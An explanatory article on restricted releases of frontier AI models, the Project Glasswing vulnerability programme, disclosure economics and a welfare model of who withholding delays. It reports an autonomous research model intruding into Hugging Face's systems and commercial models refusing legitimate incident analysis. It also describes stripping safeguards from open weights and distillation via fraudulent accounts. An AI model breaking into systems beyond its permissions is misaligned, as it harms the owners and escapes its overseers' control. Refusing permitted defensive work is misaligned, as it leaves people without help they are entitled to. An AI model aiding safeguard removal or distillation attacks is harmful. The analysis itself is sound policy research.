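# Restricting access to the most capable AI models: the strategic case, the economic objections and the precedents

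## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

A restricted release gives an AI model to some users and withholds it from others who would use it or pay for it. Companies sometimes restrict frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time. A company may release a model first to a chosen group of security teams, offer it only in some countries, or keep it for internal use. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held back a language model in 2019, AI researchers had a strong habit of publishing their work openly, and the company called its decision an experiment. By June 2026 the United States government was deciding which customers could use OpenAI's newest model. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the developer of the Claude models, had by then released a single model in two versions, one for the public and one for organisations it had vetted.

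### Hosting a model and publishing its weights

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types in. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the weights as what the model has learned, at great expense in computing. Anyone who holds them and has enough hardware can run the model, so a developer has two quite different ways of sharing it. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers send requests over the internet, through a website or through an interface that their own software can call. With open weights, the developer publishes the file and anyone can download it. (Open weights are less than open source in the traditional sense, which would include the training data and code. Many releases that developers describe as open include neither.)

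*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the difference by noting that a model is both information and a tool. Hosted access lets people use the tool without giving them the information. The provider can make users log in, monitor their requests, close the accounts of those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It loses this control over a downloaded copy. The copy's owner can retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer may never find out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weights model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A developer that regrets publishing weights can take down the file but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

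Withholding only part of a model does not work well. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about its offensive outputs. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive outputs.

Hosted access also leaks a model's abilities, though more slowly, mainly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but rivals can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges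 with Claude, even though Anthropic does not sell to China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The attributions are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in them. The counts also do not measure how much ability the three developers gained. But they show a limit on the power to withdraw access, because closing an account stops further copying but does not take back the answers already collected.

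### Forms of restriction, from mild to strict

The mildest restriction leaves the model on general sale but blocks part of what it can do. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests that touch on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, or on distillation, and an older, weaker model answers those requests instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such substitution, so most customers were unaffected. The effect on biologists was much greater, because at launch the company diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, and it admitted that the safeguards were broader than it would like. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. According to its *Claude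 Mythos 5.2*, the current pair also share one underlying model, and security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted version through two verification programmes.

Staged release gives access gradually and excludes nobody permanently. The developer may publish small versions of a model before large ones, or begin with a few users and add more later. If the first users are people who repair software, the interval before wider release is a defender-first window. The best-known case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026.

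Under trusted access, a user has to pass vetting first. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels. The ordinary GPT-5.5 has standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair holds. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, for jobs such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In OpenAI's demonstration, the ordinary model refused to write a working attack on a published software flaw. The verified defenders' version wrote one but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a live attack and used it to break into a test server. OpenAI said it did not intend the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so vetted users mostly got permission to do more, with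 little extra ability.

An embargo denies access to a whole class of users, whatever their intentions. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such regions, wherever it operates. It is debatable whether an embargo is stricter than trusted access. An embargo on a few countries leaves far more customers with access than a list of vetted defenders does, but an applicant for trusted access can offer evidence of good purposes, while a Chinese-owned firm that writes accounting software in Singapore is excluded whatever evidence it offers.

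The strictest option is to keep a model for internal use only. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) named Chinchilla as a language model that DeepMind had kept completely private. A developer can still use such a model for its own research and engineering, which creates an internal-public gap, a difference in capability between what the company works with and what anyone else can get.

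### Three aims, and who decides

Developers tend to give several reasons for a restriction at once. Anthropic justifies its ownership rule by citing both the risk that Chinese-controlled firms would build applications for hostile militaries and intelligence services and the risk that they would use Claude to compete with American and allied companies. Shevlane noted that OpenAI had both commercial reasons and concerns about mass-produced disinformation when it decided to host GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, behind an approval process. It is useful to separate these reasons because a restriction can achieve one aim without achieving another.

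One aim is to delay misuse, which restrictions usually can't prevent permanently because other developers will reach the same ability sooner or later. The concern is uplift, which Anthropic describes as help towards serious harm that a malicious user could not have found elsewhere, for instance with a search engine. A second aim is to give defenders time. This works only if somebody uses the time to find flaws and get the repairs installed, so keeping a model in-house serves this aim badly unless the developer does the repairing itself.

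The third aim is to keep an advantage over rival companies or states. The excluded party need not be dangerous, because this aim concerns relative gains, meaning how much one side gains compared with the other. Even a bank or a chemical company in a rival country counts, because it makes that country richer. Substitutes also have a different effect here. A substitute is any other way to get an equivalent capability, such as a competitor's model, stolen weights or resold access. Withholding a model delays a criminal very little if a somewhat weaker one can still break into hospitals, but it preserves some of the developer's lead over a rival company that has to use the weaker one.

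The second and third aims can conflict. Hospitals in many countries run the same software, so a plan to protect that software would give foreign defenders the model early, but a plan to preserve a national lead would withhold it from them.

In most cases so far, the developer has made the decision, writing the terms of service, designing the vetting and choosing the release date. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, OpenAI doubted that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised objective criteria such as identity checks. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that ten weeks later, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. The company agreed to this but objected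 in the same statement that such a process should not become the long-term default.

Formally this was a request. The executive order that President Trump had signed earlier that month provides for government vetting of up to 30 days before a public release and describes participation as voluntary. But two weeks before the request, a government directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had led Anthropic to take both models offline, so OpenAI probably did not feel entirely free to refuse.

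Toh and Jain compare three options for who should decide on access. Developers are fast, but nobody independent checks their work. Regulators have authority, but their thresholds are coarse and slow to change. They prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body, perhaps a national AI safety institute, that would certify who may have access to which models. The choice also matters because the deciders face different losses. A developer loses sales when it withholds a model, while most of the damage from misuse falls on other people. A government is closer to the opposite position, so the two could disagree in good faith about the same evidence.

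### GPT-2, and a test for restrictions

The first well-known restricted release of a language model was that of OpenAI's GPT-2, in February 2019. The model, introduced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), had 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) and could continue a passage of text coherently for a page or more, though it is weak by today's standards. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

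In May OpenAI named the plan staged release and published a medium-sized version, partly on the ground that many actors could already train something comparable. In August it published a version with 774 million parameters. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, but nobody had published a model of the full size. For those six months the restriction depended on the restraint of others who could have ended it. The company Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for example, had held back their own large models in the same way.

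OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Although larger language models had come out since August, the company wrote that it was finishing the staged release mainly to give others a complete test case. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. A survey by partners at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

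That last finding doesn't show whether caution helped, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The finding fits equally well with the view that nine months of caution gave people time to prepare and the view that the danger was never large.

The argument for limits became more general as models improved. In a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had been good for most software because it helps defenders more than attackers. They expected it to help attackers more in the case of highly capable models, because users can remove the safeguards, flaws take a long time to fix, and nobody can force a fix onto copies already downloaded. They concluded that some future models should not have open weights, at least at first, and recommended staged release and hosted access instead.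 They granted that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. A 2024 US government report, cited by Toh and Jain, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended building the capacity to monitor them.

Both sides of that dispute were making a comparison that OpenAI had made informally in May 2019, when it asked what other people could build without its help. The full test is that a restriction is strategically justified when the harm it prevents or the advantage it keeps is worth more than the benefits it gives up, all measured against what the excluded actors could get anyway. Those benefits include the seller's revenue, the useful work that excluded customers would have done and the flaws that outside researchers would have found.

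The last clause of the test can decide whether a restriction passes, as some invented figures show. Suppose that criminals with access to a new model would do $100 million of damage in a year, and that withholding it for the year would cost legitimate users and the seller $30 million. Without a substitute for the model, the restriction passes. Now suppose that a rival's model, already on sale, would let the same criminals do $90 million of damage. Withholding the new model then prevents only $10 million of damage, and the restriction fails. If the rival's model is still six months away, the restriction prevents $50 million of damage in the first half of the year and $5 million in the second, so it passes. The last two cases differ only in the substitution time, which is how long an excluded actor needs to obtain an adequate substitute.

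## Giving defenders access first

In a defender-first window, defenders can use the withheld model to find and repair flaws before attackers obtain a substitute that could exploit them. This approach suits software because repairs last. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser is as useful to an attacker as to the browser's maker, but once users have installed the repair, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw.

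### From a flaw to an installed repair

The developer gives the model to selected organisations, which run it on their own code or on open-source code that many others depend on. The model reports possible flaws, and a specialist tries to reproduce each one and judges how serious it is. Confirmed flaws go privately to the people who maintain the software. They write, test and publish a patch, which users then have to install. The developer releases the model to everyone only after these steps.

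Each step can stall. False alarms use up the specialists' time. A company can order its engineers to patch its product this week, but an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers with other jobs. Users put off updates, sometimes for good reasons, such as avoiding a restart of a hospital's systems on a busy day. Publishing a patch also puts users who haven't installed it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the vulnerability. Early access succeeds, roughly, if the repairs are in place before the excluded actors find a substitute for the restricted model.

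### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old bug that let anybody crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it.

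Six weeks later Anthropic published its first results under the same title, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla, which had been testing the model, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its scans of open-source code up to October. More than 33,000 of them were serious. The company based these figures on a survey of some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

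Outsiders cannot check most of this, and the number of flaws found is a poor guide to how many have been fixed. The open-source part is easier to track because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard for it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the dashboard's figures as of May, which makes a comparison possible.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
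|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Over those five months Anthropic sent out about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three a day. In May the company said the number of patches was low partly because most reports were recent, and it expected many more patches soon. That explanation now looks weak, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of the flaws reported by then. Some of the rest may be duplicates or may have been fixed without Anthropic noticing, but many are probably still open.

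Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because that figure leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

The backlog starts before reports reach maintainers, though. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. Nobody has had time to report many of the flaws that reviewers have confirmed. The patches on the dashboard are those that maintainers have published, and users may not have installed them.

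The security firm VulnCheck was more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates, and the 217 are only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Garrity traced about twice as many entries, 442, in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also objects to VulnCheck's reading of the numbers, and points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The fairer comparison is 629 patches for 5,087 reports, which is still a poor rate of 12%.

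Garrity's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without an outside firm's review, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything at once. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the effect on Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl. Stenberg received 45 reports and looked into 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still undecided. Anthropic's rate of valid findings is 94.2%, but that covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody else had already reported. Stenberg's results and Anthropic's rate can therefore both be right, and a maintainer who gets unreviewed reports will find a much smaller share of them valid than the 94.2% suggests.

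Anthropic doesn't dispute the general point. It wrote in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, 2026).

### When Anthropic would release the model

Anthropic made general release conditional on safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing the model's cyber abilities. The simple version of the mechanism delays general release until the repairs are done, but Anthropic never promised that. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, conceded that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. Later that month the company released Fable 5 to the public.

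The public got most of the model about two months after the defenders did, when most of the reported open-source flaws had no known patch. The cyber abilities are still available only to vetted users. If the safeguards hold, slow patching adds less risk from Claude, but attackers could still exploit the flaws with other companies' models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders face that deadline whatever Anthropic does with its own model.

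### Restricted releases by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has a similar arrangement under an initiative called Daybreak, which reserves a cyber model for vetted defenders. The reason is that much legitimate security work looks like an attack, so a model that refuses to help attackers also refuses many defenders. But since GPT-5.5-Cyber offered mostly fewer refusals, an attacker who found a way around those of the public model would have had nearly the same ability. (The limits on GPT-5.6 were a different matter, because the government had asked for them.)

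Google followed in the autumn. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) carried an AFP report that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. On 28 October a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in the independent tester Artificial Analysis's rankings while only selected users could run it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis ranked third, behind the latest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

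That pace is awkward for defenders. Argon was the company's best model for four weeks. Software maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, so a maintainer who received a report the day Argon launched would still have had about two months left when Neon came out.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

The 90-day convention has an exception for patches that come sooner. The finder then publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users can install it first. Economists studied such delays long before language models could find flaws. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a software company that decides when to patch and a body acting in the public interest that decides when to publish. The company pays the whole cost of patching quickly but bears only part of its users' losses, so it typically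 patches later than is best for society. The threat of publication can make it patch sooner.

An example with invented figures shows how a threat to publish a flaw can speed up a patch. A company can patch the flaw in 30 days for $3 million or in 90 days for $1 million. Attackers would cost its users $1 million if it chose the quick patch and $6 million if it chose the slow one. If the company bears a fifth of those losses, the quick patch costs it $3.2 million in all and the slow one $2.2 million, so it waits, even though this raises the total cost to company and users from $4 million to $7 million. Now suppose the person who found the flaw threatens to publish it on day 30, which would raise users' losses under the slow patch to $15 million. That patch would then cost the company $4 million, so it patches within 30 days and prevents the losses that publication would have caused.

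This works on a company that is slow to act. It does much less for a volunteer who is already working as hard as they can, and several open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. They need money or help. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the fund consists of credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for automated patching, which may well help, but they don't pay maintainers for their time.

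Keeping a flaw secret for longer also carries risk, because other people can find it. According to VulnCheck, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, out of 7,349 entries. Some of these could be repeats within Anthropic's own findings. Garrity interprets the increase as others finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. If that is even partly right, attackers can probably find some of these flaws too.

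The PHP case shows what can happen when secrecy ends earlier than planned. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites were fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

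The damage was therefore mostly disruption, at least in those first days. But a rumour like this helps attackers more than it used to. Anybody can download PHP's source code and set a model to look for the hole, and knowing that one exists saves a lot of searching. Anthropic partly accounts for this in its ledger by withholding the name of the affected project until the period of secrecy ends. For each unpublished finding, the ledger gives a cryptographic fingerprint, which lets the company prove later what it knew and when.

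### The defenders who are not on the list

Fifty organisations is a tiny share of those that have software to defend. Anthropic itself has estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. A restriction that gives Microsoft access but excludes a regional hospital could widen the gap between their defences.

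The main reply is that a few organisations write the software that everyone else runs. When Microsoft patches Windows, hospitals that run it get the patch too. Anthropic chose its partners on this basis. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

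This reply works for Windows but is weak for anything the hospital built or configured itself. It also assumes that lack of access isn't what delays repairs, which may be wrong for firms with their own engineers. In three weeks last spring, customers of Anthropic's scanning tool Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but Anthropic attributes the speed to these firms fixing their own code. Many more firms like them could have made use of Mythos in April.

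Anthropic has since moved some way towards the critics' position. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches but does not let customers ask the model for an attack. In October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened three levels of access to applicants, and existing Glasswing members moved to the least restricted one. In a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for unvetted users, 46 at the basic defensive level, and none at the next level up, which covers authorised attacks on a client's systems. Wider access also increases the risk of leaks, because information can leak from each new organisation.

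### "Too dangerous to release" as marketing

Announcing that a model is too powerful to sell also advertises it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both the launch of Mythos and OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, but allows that the caution may be justified. It argues that a company whose model is ahead of its competitors' has little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepares the commercial version. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details, and says it is simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

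The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, granted on launch day that such talk builds buzz but thought the caution warranted. He checked one claim himself by tracing the OpenBSD fix to a recent change in code that was otherwise 27 years old. He also quoted Linux and curl maintainers who said AI-written security reports had recently gone from rubbish to real. Their comments are good evidence of a general danger, but they don't show that Mythos was special, because the maintainers were talking about reports from all AI tools.

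Much of the disagreement goes away if finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the older, publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. A patient attacker could close much of that gap by running the weaker model more often. The gap in exploitation was much larger. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a rerun of the same experiment. These are Anthropic's own tests, although the company also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

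Garrity argues against the alarm on different grounds, noting that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he traced to Anthropic. But attackers never exploit most published flaws, and a successful programme of early repair would also keep the number low, so the count is weak evidence. The restriction does have publicity value, but judging by the exploit results, there was also a real reason for it.

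### Why biology is different

Anthropic restricts its strongest models for biology as well as for cybersecurity, because people could misuse them to make weapons. A head start for defenders helps much less in biology. A developer can fix a software flaw and send the fix to millions of machines, and attackers can then no longer use the flaw against those machines. If someone uses a model to work out how to make a virus more dangerous, the defence may be a vaccine that scientists have to develop, test and manufacture and that people have to accept, and it may turn out that no vaccine is available.

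Vetted scientists can still use the time to design treatments with the same model, and governments can use it to improve their monitoring for outbreaks or require companies that make DNA to order to screen customers' requests. But these defences are general and take years to build. There is no list of specific vulnerabilities to fix, so there is no obvious point at which the model becomes safe to release. A restriction on biology therefore has to be justified mainly by the misuse it delays. It may have to last much longer, which would hinder the many biologists whose ordinary questions a classifier flags as dangerous.

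## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

How much misuse a restriction delays depends on who wants the model and how quickly they can find an equivalent. A foreign intelligence service can try to steal the weights or open thousands of fraudulent accounts. A small-time criminal may have to wait until another developer publishes a comparable model, and so may a hospital with two people in its IT department. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses these differences in a welfare model, a set of equations that adds up a policy's benefits and harms for society as a whole. The equations are fairly simple and are useful mainly for showing which facts an argument about delay depends on. Researchers now have rough measurements of some of those facts.

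### Commey's groups and policies

Commey divides the people who might use a powerful AI model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the money and skill to seek a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get, so a public release increases their number. Defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies with software to protect.

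Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have a substitution rate, λ, equal to one divided by their average substitution time in years. A rate of 0.95 means an average wait of about 1.05 years, and a rate of 4 means three months. Commey assumes that the rate stays constant, so a group that has searched for a year without finding a substitute still faces the same average wait as it did at the start.

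When a group has several routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add up. Suppose that stealing the weights would take a state two years on average and distillation would take one. The rates are 0.5 and 1 per year, or 1.5 combined, so the state can expect a substitute after eight months. A hospital can't lawfully use stolen weights, which is one reason to think that defenders are slower. Commey expects opportunists to be slower still, with a rate that may be close to zero while a restriction lasts, and counts their misuse as an ongoing harm of making the model public.

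The developer has four policies to choose from. It can keep the model behind hosted or vetted access indefinitely (controlled access), or give selected defenders the model early and publish the weights later (a defender-first window). It can also publish the weights at once, either with removable safeguards or with hardly any. Commey assumes that the safeguards make no difference to sophisticated adversaries but may deter opportunists.

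### When restriction favours adversaries

Suppose that the developer withholds the model indefinitely. After t years, a group with rate λ has found a substitute with probability 1 − exp(−λt). Commey gives less weight to later access by multiplying it by exp(−ρt), where ρ is a yearly discount rate. Adding this up over all future time gives the group's total access:

access = 1/ρ − 1/(λ + ρ) = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

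A group that had the model from the first day would get 1/ρ, so under restriction it gets λ/(λ + ρ) of that. This fraction rises with λ, the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so a restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster.

Commey sets ρ at 0.35 and the substitution rates at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These central values are illustrative and don't come from data. With them, sophisticated adversaries get 73% of full access and defenders get 67%. Publishing the weights would close this gap by giving both groups full access, provided both could use them immediately.

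A related result is that immediate publication would increase access most for opportunists, then defenders, then sophisticated adversaries. After one year of restriction, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate publication would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. An opportunist with no other way to get the model would have gained nearly 100 points.

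### What else counts

A release can therefore do more harm than good even if it helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because opportunists may be numerous enough to outweigh both groups. Publishing weights also has a one-time drawback, which Commey calls irreversibility, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

The same model may also be more useful to one group than to the other. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release still adds more capability for adversaries (0.68 units) than for defenders (0.61). If defenders are the faster group, with a rate of 1.5 against 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders even when the model is equally useful to both.

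Other considerations favour release. Many independent maintainers can cover more code than a few selected partners, and customers gain privacy and control when they run a model themselves. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding this one may deprive defenders of a tool without denying the state anything. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, ran into that last problem in July 2026. An autonomous agent had broken into parts of its production systems, and the response team wanted to use AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weights model, on its own computers. The intruder was mainly an internal research model that OpenAI had been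 testing with reduced safeguards. As Commey points out, one incident can't show how often safeguards block defenders, or how long the refusals delayed the team in this case.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders make faster use of an open model. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, saying a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The reply is convincing for hospitals, but less so for a browser maker whose own engineers can ship a fix to all users within days.

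### The threshold for release

To combine these terms, Commey uses a simplified version of the equations in which harm is proportional to capability. It has a threshold: below a certain substitution rate for sophisticated adversaries, controlled access is better, and above it, publishing the weights is better. The threshold is

rate* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is the advantage that controlled access would have over publication if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm these adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day.

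The formula compares what a restriction prevents with what it gives up. Sophisticated adversaries get the fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of full access anyway, so a restriction prevents only the remaining share, ρ/(λ + ρ), of the harm they would do. It gives up the net value of release's other effects, which is better defence and ordinary benefits minus opportunistic misuse and irreversibility. If θ is 0.6, this net value equals 40% of the harm sophisticated adversaries would do with full access, so the restriction has to prevent more than 40% of that harm. With ρ = 0.35, it does so if their substitution rate λ is below 0.525 a year, meaning that substitution takes them more than about 1.9 years on average.

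There may be no threshold between 0 and 1. If opportunistic misuse and irreversibility outweigh the benefits of release, θ is above 1, and controlled access is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. If the benefits exceed all the harm these adversaries could do, θ is below 0, and release is better even if they would never find a substitute.

### Whether defenders finish in time

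For a defender-first window, Commey works out the probability that selected defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If μ is the rate at which these defenders finish and τ is the length of the window in years, the probability is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the deadline.

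Commey's central value for μ is 2.5, which means defenders take just under five months on average. With a three-month window, they finish in time with a probability of about 0.42 if the adversaries' rate is 0.95, and about 0.31 if it is 4. Extending the window to a year raises the probability to 0.70 against the slower adversaries, but only to 0.38 against the faster ones, because most of those races are over within three months. If μ is 0.5, the probability against the faster adversaries is only 0.11, even with a year-long window.

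### The simulation

Commey then compared the four policies using equations in which a large capability gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Commey ran the comparison on 2,048 combinations of thirteen uncertain inputs, such as the substitution rates and the amount of opportunistic misuse, with values spread across ranges that Commey chose.

| Policy | Welfare at the central values | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
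|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the central values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years performs slightly better than the alternatives. That is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so the length is not a recommendation.

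Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations that Commey tried, but such shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how many of the combinations resemble the real world. The shares also depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrower, but in 32.3% when they are wider, nearly the same as the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights.

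The simulation is more informative about which inputs matter. Controlled access is best 25.3% of the time in the quarter of combinations where adversaries are slowest relative to defenders, and 12.9% of the time in the quarter where they are fastest. Opportunistic misuse has a stronger effect, moving the share from 2.5% where misuse is lowest to 38.2% where it is highest. On these numbers, how many unskilled people would misuse a public model matters at least as much as whether China will get the capability anyway, which is often the focus of public debate about restrictions.

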